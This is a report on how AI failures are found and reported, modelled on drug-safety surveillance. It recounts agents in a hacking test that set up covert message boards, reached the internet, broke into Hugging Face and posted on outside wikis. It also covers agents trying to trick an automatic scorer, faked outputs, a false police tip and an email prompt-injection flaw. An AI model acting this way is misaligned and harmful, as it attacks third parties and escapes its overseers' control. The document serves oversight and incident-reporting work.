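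The public learned of this because Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned researcher, went looking for traces of AI agents on the open internet. According to Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, nobody had tipped them off. The Hugging Face intrusion had become public in July, and they wondered whether other agents had left traces. They asked an AI model which kinds of website such agents might have been able to write on, worked through its suggestions, and found DseWiki in late August.

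Epidemiologists would call this case finding, a deliberate search for more cases after the first is known. It worked partly because wiki software keeps old versions of pages. The moderator had deleted many of the posts, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes. They counted about 18,000 posts and published their findings on 4 September.

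Within hours a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had given their data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to a group of volunteers that had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gave a slightly different count. Reuters found that investigators' totals varied but were all above ten, and could not verify each claim. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008. Searching for the same names and phrases will mainly find agents that resemble those already found, so a group with different habits could remain undetected.

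OpenAI's responsibility for the German wiki is now established. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards. Until then the evidence was only suggestive, because anyone can sign a post "OpenAIResearcher", and the internet addresses that investigators traced pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other customers. The evidence for most of the additional websites is still only suggestive, and as of 10 September volunteers had not traced most of them to any company.

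Claims about what OpenAI knew in June are also inferences. Von Arx and colleagues believe that its staff discovered the message board on 21 June and shut the agents down. The timing is consistent with this, and 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki on 26 June alone. But the agents may also have stopped because a training run or test ended on schedule. In September, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which sounds later than June. Both accounts could be true if the people who visited the wiki in June did not tell senior colleagues. Four sources also told Reuters that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

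On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. The company said that its disclosure practices had to "expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

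The agents could install software from a shared internal server. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on this server asking other agents for a file it could not reach. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's account leaves out how the team interpreted this and whom it told.

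On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found signs that somebody had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found, and the security tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

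By 8 July agents had reached the internet again, through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. It later reconstructed roughly 17,600 agent actions from its own logs, according to the law firm Steptoe. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

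Two days later OpenAI's security tool flagged more odd activity, again from an ExploitGym run. On 20 July responders searched files that the agents had stored on an outside service and found login credentials for Hugging Face. They contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they took about a day to combine it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

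The detection lag depends on what counts as the failure. If the failure is agents breaking into an outside company's servers, the lag was nine days, from 11 to 20 July. If it is agents setting up their own communication channels and using them to get around restrictions, the lag was 69 days from the first note. The responders of 27 June had the main facts after 46 days.

Those responders had explained the alert correctly, but it looked harmless because a network scan is unremarkable in a test that asks agents to hack. The high background rate of hacking hid the real problem, as the background rate of heart attacks had hidden the ones rofecoxib caused.

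OpenAI's monitoring of agents' written reasoning previously concentrated on internal coding work, and the company has since extended it to training and testing. It says the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the system will catch the next failure, since OpenAI expanded it after the incident and knew what to look for. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule alone might not have stopped the run on 27 June, because the responders had an explanation for what they saw. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The list should help if agents do the same thing again.

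### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two nonprofits to examine how the agents had behaved: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts (stored records of an agent's actions and reasoning) and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used this board and about 700 had joined the attack.

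METR also came to a different view of the agents' motive. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to steal the test answers, but METR concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for their data. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They did not get a broader set, covering nearly all the agents that had used the main board, until the third visit. They had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure, and they could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

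Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found no case of them deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out. It did find ordinary mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. About 7% of the transcripts also contained outputs that the original agents had faked, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot.

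The investigation's scope was its most important limit for a history of detection. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the subjects it left out by agreement, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had set the terms itself. So the only account of who saw which alert, and what they decided, is OpenAI's. It is unflattering enough to be fairly credible, but METR and Redwood did not check it.

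METR's investigators also knew that a report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Where the chain broke

| | GPT-4o update | Wiki incident | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known occurrence | Testing before 24 April 2025 | 11 May 2026; 24 May on the German wiki | First note between agents on 12 May 2026; break-in on 11 July |
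| First people known to see it | OpenAI's expert testers | A moderator, on 2 June | An OpenAI team, around 26 May |
| What observers took it for | A change in tone and style | Spam | Unknown in May; on 27 June, part of a security test that could continue |
| Who recognised it as new | OpenAI, on 27 April, after users complained | Outside researchers, in late August; perhaps OpenAI staff on 21 June | Hugging Face, by 16 July, as an attack by an AI agent; OpenAI, on 20 July, as its own agents' work |
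| Detection lag | 3 days from the start of the rollout | About 3 months from the first post on the German wiki; 4 weeks if OpenAI recognised it in June | 69 days from the first note; 9 days from the break-in |
| Public disclosure by OpenAI | Within a week of the rollout | 5 September, the day after the researchers published | 21 July |

Someone noticed each of these failures early. Testers noticed the flattery before the launch, the moderator noticed the posts nine days after they began, and the OpenAI team noticed the message board after about two weeks. If they had all acted like the alert clinicians in the medical cases, the detection lags would have been much shorter.

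The moderator did not recognise the posts as anything new. Even a wiki moderator who suspects that AI agents have filled a website has no obvious place to report it, whereas a doctor with an odd case can phone the health department. The moderator would have had to guess which company owned the agents, then find someone there willing to take the report.

Inside OpenAI, the main weakness was in pooling observations. Different people saw the message board in May, the scanning in June and the failed server in July, and nobody with the authority to stop the agents knew of all three. In the wiki incident, if Von Arx and colleagues are right about the visitors, OpenAI staff were looking at one improvised message board on 26 June, and the company's security responders found another on 27 June. The researchers think that two separate groups of agents were responsible. Two independent cases of the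 same strange behaviour in two days would have been a strong signal to anyone who knew of both, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

Testers of the GPT-4o update noticed the problem and reported it, but the company gave their report too little weight. A direct test of their suspicion might have helped, such as giving the old and new versions the same hundred bad ideas and counting how many each one praised. Better reporting channels would not have helped much, since the company had already considered the report.

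It is easy to judge people too harshly for explaining the early signs away, because after a disaster investigators can nearly always find an alert that somebody dismissed, and they rarely count the dismissed alerts that came to nothing. Suppose one alert in 200 marks the start of something serious. Staff who dismiss every alert will then be right 99.5% of the time, and to them this will feel like good judgement. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its responders handled that spring, so we can't tell whether the alert of 27 June stood out.

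Once people recognised the problem, OpenAI acted quickly. It began to withdraw the GPT-4o update within a day, and on 20 July it started shutting down the agents' access within hours. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion one day after linking it to its own agents, but by then the victim had already announced the attack. It disclosed the wiki incident only after outsiders had published the evidence.

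These three cases are a poor sample of AI failures in general because they were relatively easy for outsiders to notice. The flattery appeared on hundreds of millions of people's screens, the wiki posts were on the open internet, and Hugging Face had its own security team and a reason to complain. Harms that develop in private conversations, such as chatbot-related delusions, are much harder to see from outside. If public and private failures were equally common, but people discovered 80% of the public ones and only 10% of the private ones, eight out of nine known failures would be public.

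The sample also leans towards one company, but this is little evidence about the others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which reviewed its stored test runs, and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. At the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, agents used a public code repository as a shared message board, and most of these agents ran on an Anthropic model.

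Developers catch some failures before the public sees any sign of them. OpenAI describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that showed unwanted behavior existing evaluations had not captured. A limited group of staff was using the model under monitoring, so the company could spot the problems, pause access and write new evaluations. Outsiders know about this case only because OpenAI chose to describe it, and they cannot count the cases that developers kept to themselves or never noticed.

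For the same reason, the lags in the table are probably shorter than is typical. A failure that began in June 2026 and takes two years to come to light cannot be in the table yet. A list of new diseases drawn up in 1980 would have left out AIDS, although HIV was already spreading.

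## Finding and equipping people who will notice

Doctors notice new harms partly because, in their work, they see many patients with similar complaints, learn what is normal, and have someone to call when a case looks odd. Few people who see AI systems go wrong have all these advantages, so anyone running surveillance for AI failures has to work out who has some of them and how to supply the rest.

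### What makes a clinician a good detector

In 1941 the Australian eye doctor Norman Gregg noticed that many of the babies he saw with cataracts had mothers who caught rubella while pregnant. Studies comparing affected with unaffected children later confirmed the link, according to *Evaluation of the Reproductive and Developmental Risks of Caffeine*.

Being an eye specialist helped Gregg notice the pattern. Suppose an infection causes cataracts in 100 babies in a country in one year. If each baby goes to one of 1,000 family doctors at random, only about five of those doctors will see two or more cases. If the family doctors then refer all the babies to ten eye specialists, each specialist will see about ten.

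Experience of ordinary cases also lets clinicians make distinctions that a dataset may lack. *Hormone Pregnancy Tests Were Teratogenic* argues that epidemiological studies usually group birth defects with too little regard for their different causes, whereas clinicians recognise characteristic patterns and have identified most of the known causes that way. The caffeine paper also credits clinicians with these discoveries, but both papers rely partly on the same earlier work, so they are closer to one source than two. The caffeine paper also warns that when a single report describes a malformed baby whose mother took a drug, the drug is rarely the cause. The clinician's job at this stage is to raise a suspicion for others to test.

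Time with the patient matters because the crucial fact may have nothing to do with the complaint, as when a mother's tingling hands led Lenz to suspect thalidomide. Doctors also have a professional reason to report an odd case, because a journal may publish it under their name. According to *The clinical case report*, such reports can make readers more likely to spot similar cases among their own patients.

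### Who could do this for AI

Users see their own conversations in full and bring knowledge that testers lack. An accountant, for example, may see at once that a chatbot has misapplied a tax rule. But users rarely see anyone else's conversations, so they have trouble telling a new kind of failure from a one-off mistake. A user who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may not see a failure at all. Relatives can notice that someone has changed over several weeks, though they usually can't read the conversations.

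People mostly report problems to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. With AI, the service provider is often a company that has built its product on another company's model, so it would have to pass the complaint on to the model's developer.

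Other users post on social media. This worked for the flattery in GPT-4o, but Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that it works only for problems that spread well online. A failure that affects a few hundred people and looks dull in a screenshot will probably get little attention. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use that collects people's reports about a particular AI system and looks for patterns in them.

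Like clinicians, customer support staff who handle 50 complaints a day about the same chatbot soon learn which are routine. But they hear only from customers who complain, and they have little reason to spend time on a strange case if their employer judges them by how fast they close cases. Their reports go to a supervisor and perhaps a product team, and may never reach the model's developer.

Site moderators know what normal activity on their site looks like, and they can see what AI agents do there without being any AI company's customer. But they can't see who controls an account, and they have no obvious person to report problems to, as was the case on the German wiki.

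Psychiatrists share most of other clinicians' advantages, but they usually lack a record of exposure to AI, because patients' notes list prescriptions and not chatbot use. They have to ask patients about it and, ideally, read the conversations. They can publish a case report, which is slow but reaches colleagues. Teachers see thirty pupils do the same assignment, so they may spot the same invented quotation in six essays, but they don't see the conversations behind them. They can report the problem to the head teacher or the software's supplier.

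Software developers who use AI agents can often read a log of every action an agent took. The log can reveal that the agent got the right answer by a forbidden method, which the answer alone would not show. But most people read logs only when the result is wrong, so they will tend to miss these cases. Developers who find a problem can report it to the company whose model they use, if there is one able to act.

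That is less likely with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that the original developers have trouble observing incidents and recommends collecting reports all along the supply chain. Otherwise, a failure in an agent running on a small firm's own computers might be visible only to that firm.

Outside researchers can run one test on many systems and look where nobody else is looking, as the discoverers of the German message board did. But they don't see private conversations. They also have trouble finding the right place to report flaws, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know of the existing channels, even those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had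 between 7 and 53 fields. Three of the four AI developers' forms were for vulnerabilities only, so a flaw in a chatbot's behavior that nobody is exploiting might not qualify. Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to fill in a form for each, because there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

Employees of AI companies can see internal alerts, stored transcripts and models that the public has never used. They often know only their own team's part of what happened, as at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, and speaking up may delay a colleague's launch. Most would first tell a manager or an internal safety team. California also has a portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes, where developers of the most advanced models and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents.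 According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain reports from companies or their employees through records requests. This protects the people who report but keeps outside researchers from spotting a pattern.

### How much medicine loses

Doctors do not report most of the adverse drug reactions they see, even though medicine has the observers, forms and agencies for reporting them. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions researchers found through intensive searching with those that had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions were missing from the reporting system, and the middle half of studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

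Doctors often fail to report even severe reactions. In the five hospital studies that counted these separately, a median of 95% went unreported. In five studies of general practice, the median was 80%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its national programme received reports of 4% of them.

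These studies mostly counted reactions that doctors already knew about. Nobody can count unrecognised reactions in the same way, so the loss among them could be higher or lower.

Under-reporting delays discovery because more people have to come to harm before a pattern appears. Suppose an investigator needs three reports to suspect a problem, and each case independently has a 6% chance of producing one. About 88 cases must occur for a 90% chance of at least three reports. If the chance of a report rises to 24%, 21 cases are enough.

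In 1976 the British physician William Inman listed reasons why doctors do not report adverse drug reactions, which became known as his "seven deadly sins". Other researchers have since added to the list. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) looked for these reasons in 65 studies published between 2007 and 2021. The table gives the most relevant ones, with examples of how each might arise with AI.

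| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 65 studies | Average share of respondents | How it might arise with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 86% | 38% | A teacher thinks only dangerous answers count |
| No time or motivation | 85% | 33% | A support agent has twenty customers waiting |
| Belief that products on the market are safe | 46% | 29% | A user assumes the company has tested for this |
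| Fear of looking foolish | 45% | 27% | A tester has only a feeling that something is off |
| Doubt about the cause | 34% | 34% | A psychiatrist can't tell whether heavy chatbot use came before the illness |
| No form to hand | 34% | 37% | A moderator finds no form for reporting agents |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% | A researcher has broken a company's terms of service |
| Belief that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% | A user sees one strange reply and moves on |
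| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% | A developer's last three reports got no answer |

The second column can mislead because it partly reflects which reasons each survey included. Lack of feedback came up in only six studies, but in those, an average of 29% of respondents gave it as a reason, slightly more than feared looking foolish. The results also depend on who answered. Response rates ranged from 16% to 100%, and none of the studies described the people who did not respond, who may well ignore reporting forms too.

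Some of these reasons matter more than others for finding new failures. Doctors who believe only serious or unexpected reactions are worth reporting will leave out routine ones, which does little harm to the search for new reactions. Doubt and embarrassment probably do more harm, because doctors can't be confident of a link that nobody has described. A form for AI failures should therefore make clear that the sender needs no proof, and that "this was odd and I can't explain it" is enough.

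Professional credit can also backfire. In two of the 65 studies, health professionals held back reports because they wanted to publish the cases themselves.

### What gets people to report

Training health professionals increases reporting, at least for a while. In *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues (2024) found 11 randomised trials of such training and could combine five of them. Training raised the odds of a report almost fivefold (odds ratio 4.74, 95% confidence interval 2.46 to 9.12), though results varied widely between trials. Workshops had the largest effect (odds ratio 6.26). Phone calls had an odds ratio of 2.59, but the confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 8.73, so they may have had no effect.

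The most relevant result comes from a 2006 trial in Portugal, which assigned 1,388 doctors to two half-hour training sessions, with a reminder card and a report form, and compared them with 5,063 doctors who received no training. The trained doctors reported about ten times as many adverse drug reactions and about thirty times as many unexpected ones. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 4.5 to 201, so the training very probably increased reports of unexpected reactions, but by how much is very uncertain.

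The effect also fades. The odds ratio was 17 four months after workshops, 4.0 at eight months, 3.5 at a year and 3.1 at sixteen months. An Israeli study, *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, combined posters, lectures, online learning and reminders, and found 74 times as many reports as in the comparison group, followed by a gradual decline. The programme ran in only one medical centre, with two others for comparison, so something else about that centre could explain part of the difference.

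The obvious step for a company with an AI product to copy is a short session for support staff, held two or three times a year, with real examples and a reporting form they can reach in one click. The medical trials counted reports but did not test whether anyone discovered harm sooner, so the company should also track what the extra reports contain.

Reporting rates can be high. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Unprecedented AI failures are harder to report because, unlike bird strikes, they are unfamiliar, have no category of their own, and are easy to mistake for something else.

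Easier forms should help too. In the studies that mentioned the lack of an easy form, more than a third of respondents blamed it for underreporting. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a system, also called FLARE-AI, that accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw, requires only six fields and can send one report to several developers, databases and agencies. They have tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting.

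### Designing a reporting scheme

An organiser first has to decide whether to take reports from everyone or to recruit a panel. An open scheme can catch a rare problem wherever it occurs, and it reaches people whom professionals overlook. A Danish register of suspected drug reactions included 75 young children with birth defects that someone had attributed to a drug. For 12 of them (16%), all the reports came from people who were not health professionals, according to *Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting of Congenital Malformations*.

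An open reporting scheme fills up with ordinary complaints, and the organiser can't tell whether silence means that nothing happened. With a panel, the organiser knows who is watching and can ask them. England's Drug Safety Research Unit has used this approach for selected new drugs. It sent the family doctors who prescribed them questionnaires about clinical events, including ones the doctors did not suspect the drug of causing. An AI company could run both an open form and a panel, and check one when the other produces a report.

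Payment can steer people towards the wrong problems. Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws, and some AI developers do the same. To pay for each valid report, a company must define what is valid. Google, for example, lists four categories of attack through prompts and accepts three in its programme. A bounty hunter has no financial reason to investigate something that fits none of the categories. Paying panel members for their time avoids this. Dai and colleagues mention another option, which is to reward reports that later turn out to describe a real problem, though the reporter may then wait months for the reward.

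Reporters may also want to hide their names. Wei and Heim conclude from studies in several industries that fear of reprisals is a major reason people keep quiet. Yet only three of the 12 AI channels that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports. Full anonymity is a particular problem for new failures, because the investigator will almost certainly have questions and can't ask the reporter.

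American aviation has a good compromise. Pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. American railways copied it, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim suspect that an AI scheme could also attract few companies, because AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. AI companies also have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting schemes.

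Feedback requires few resources by comparison. The organiser can tell each reporter what happened to their report, and tell everyone what the reports have revealed. Besides replying to each complaint, the organiser needs to look for patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to financial companies, which have to respond. Academics who analysed these complaints together found troubling trends, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from patterns in the complaints.

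Researchers who deliberately test AI systems also need legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes companies suspending researchers' accounts without warning or appeal, under terms of service that forbade much safety testing. Some researchers responded by choosing milder topics or by showing their findings only to close contacts. The paper proposes that companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and stop suspending accounts for it, for instance by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers.

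Legal protection for good-faith researchers has improved somewhat. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy may not cover all AI research, so in January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a voluntary safe harbour. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies adopting it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if others do. Researchers still have to check whether a company has signed up.

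Protection for testers does little to help people who find a failure during ordinary use. A support agent who tells another company about a fault in a shared model is more likely to worry about breaching an employment contract than about breaking hacking laws.

### Can a panel stand in for a profession?

A fair objection to this approach is that AI has no equivalent of clinicians. Nobody trains for years to recognise how chatbots affect people, and no profession routinely sees people whom chatbots have harmed. One reply is that an organiser could recruit a panel to fill this role. How well this would work depends on the failure and on who is on the panel.

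Suppose a panel of 2,000 ordinary users each hold 50 conversations a week with a chatbot. They will encounter a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 about ten times a week. A panel of this modest size is therefore large enough to detect failures this common, provided that some of its members recognise what they see.

The same panel would probably miss a rare harm. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them in a year, or 5,000 people. The panel has only about a 2% chance of including any of them. Now suppose that one in ten of the people harmed sees a psychiatrist, and that a second panel includes 1% of psychiatrists, who see a typical share of these patients. That panel can expect five cases a year. Psychiatrists do better because, as with Gregg, other people send them the relevant cases. So a panel for rare harms should consist of people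 to whom others bring their problems, such as psychiatrists and support staff.

Existing panels of testers are less promising. OpenAI chooses outside testers from applicants and assigns their work, and some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. That is too little time to learn how a model normally behaves, especially if the model changes every few months. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that researchers have a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff makes it easier to get into its programmes. Testers with similar backgrounds will probably share blind spots.

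An independent organiser can recruit more widely. In 2020 and 2021 the nonprofit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect volunteers' reports of YouTube videos they regretted watching. The main result, as described by Dai and colleagues, was that YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos. The study also found that people who did not speak English fared worst. Mozilla had chosen the main question in advance, so the study was closer to an evaluation than to open-ended surveillance. Still, it suggests that untrained people can supply useful evidence if someone pools their reports.

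Experience matters more when the failure is subtle, as it was for GPT-4o's testers. An organiser can build this experience by keeping the same people on the panel for years and paying them for several hours a week.

The shared knowledge of a profession is harder to replace. A young doctor learns from thousands of cases that other doctors have described, and hears about new ones through journals and colleagues. An AI panel would need its own version, perhaps a short monthly bulletin in which members describe cases they couldn't explain. In the psychiatric example, the five cases would probably turn up in five different clinics, and each psychiatrist would have little reason to suspect the chatbot until they read about the other four.

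## What to record, and which failures the law requires to be reported

Suppose those five psychiatrists each report their case. If one names the chatbot and quotes what it wrote, but another mentions only "heavy use of an AI app", nobody can tell whether the two patients ran into the same problem.

### What a report needs

Drug regulators in Europe and the United States treat a report of a suspected reaction as valid if it has four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The patient's initials or age are enough to meet the patient requirement. Regulators require so little because they can ask for missing details later, but only if someone has submitted a report.

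The reporter, the harmed person and the description of what went wrong carry over easily from drug reports to AI reports. The product is harder to identify, because "the shop's chatbot" could mean several model versions with different instructions and tools, whereas a drug's name and batch number identify almost exactly what the patient took.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and configured the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes in handling these, such as overlooking a crucial input. For example, a support agent normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. If the order system refuses the lookup because it has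 had too many requests, the agent sometimes gives generic advice instead. Someone who reads only the conversation will probably blame the model, but the record of the failed lookup shows that the problem began with the order system.

The table lists what an investigator would want to know about the refund chatbot.

| Item | Example | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's own account | "It promised my money back, and the shop says it never does that" | Customer |
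| Outcome | The customer sent the goods back and got nothing | Customer and shop |
| Setting | The shop's website, in Spanish, after 40 messages | Customer and shop |
| Transcript | The exact promise, and what the customer wrote before it | Shop or model developer |
| Model and version | The version that the developer released on 3 March | Model developer |
| System instructions | "Always keep the customer happy" | Shop |
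| Tools | A lookup of the refund policy that returned an error | Shop |

Nobody has all seven. In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on AI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as one of the matters still to clarify.

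Ezell and colleagues would include many details in the report, among them the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and a description of every tool and what it allowed the agent to do. It is reasonable to ask a developer for these details, but not a customer. It would be better for the customer to write a few sentences and for the software to attach the rest. OpenAI already does something similar. Users can include a conversation's ID with a complaint, and staff can then use it to find the logs.

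The transcript cannot replace the reporter's account, because a transcript of the refund promise looks like good service to anyone who does not know the shop's policy.

### What developers should keep

Many reports will arrive weeks after the event, so investigators depend on what the developer has stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete records of the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers. Developers should also record each tool's errors and its state before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They should log the changes to each model version too, because a model can change while its name stays the same, as the L-tryptophan pills did.

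EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories leave out why the assistant followed the instructions, so outsiders cannot determine which of two failures occurred. The assistant may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. These failures call for different repairs, and an investigator would need the original email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning to identify the right one. Even the written reasoning can mislead, because it does not always match the process behind the model's answer.

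Transcripts contain people's secrets, which is a reason not to keep them for long. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Ezell and colleagues recommend similar practices, with longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers opt for no storage, which may make it impossible to investigate in any depth a failure those customers encounter.

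Extending storage after an alarm works well for known kinds of failure, but a new kind may raise no alarm for months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company did not detect this until late September. Under a 30-day limit, the company would have deleted the transcript before anyone looked for it.

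A developer could reduce this problem by keeping a small random sample for much longer. Suppose people hold a billion conversations a week with a model, and the developer keeps 1% of them for two years. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a million, the sample will contain about ten cases from each week, or 1,040 in all. That is plenty for case finding, even though the developer deletes the other 99% of conversations on the normal schedule. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a billion, the whole sample would contain only about one case, so the developer would still depend on reports.

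### Why categories hide new failures

Suppose the shop's complaint form has a menu with four options: rude, wrong information, too slow, other. The customer with the refund promise picks "wrong information". That month, 900 other customers pick it too, because the chatbot has been giving the wrong opening hours. The new failure is recorded as one of 901 complaints about a problem the shop thinks it understands.

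Real classification schemes have the same weakness. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Paeth and colleagues of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. One involved a misidentified stop sign and the other involved unexpected braking. A scheme without enough detail could record both as collisions that caused physical injury and had the same technical cause, so an analyst would see one failure mode instead of two.

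Someone designing a menu of failure types has to decide in advance what can go wrong, as does someone writing an evaluation. An "other" option helps only if somebody reads what people write there.

Free text avoids this because people can describe what they saw without knowing what to call it. An organiser needs to ask only what happened and what the reporter expected instead. The second question is useful because the answer can include things the reporter knows, such as the shop's real refund policy.

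But free text is slow to read and hard to count, and two people may describe the same event in different words. Analysts need categories to compare numbers across thousands of reports and to use the statistical methods in the next section. Drug agencies therefore code each suspected reaction with a standard dictionary and also keep the narrative.

When the reporter describes the failure first and trained staff assign the category later, the original description is still available even if the category is wrong. Staff can then recode old reports once somebody has described a new failure. In 1989 no medical dictionary had an entry for eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, so anyone looking for earlier cases needed records that mentioned both muscle pain and a high eosinophil count.

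### What the incident databases collect

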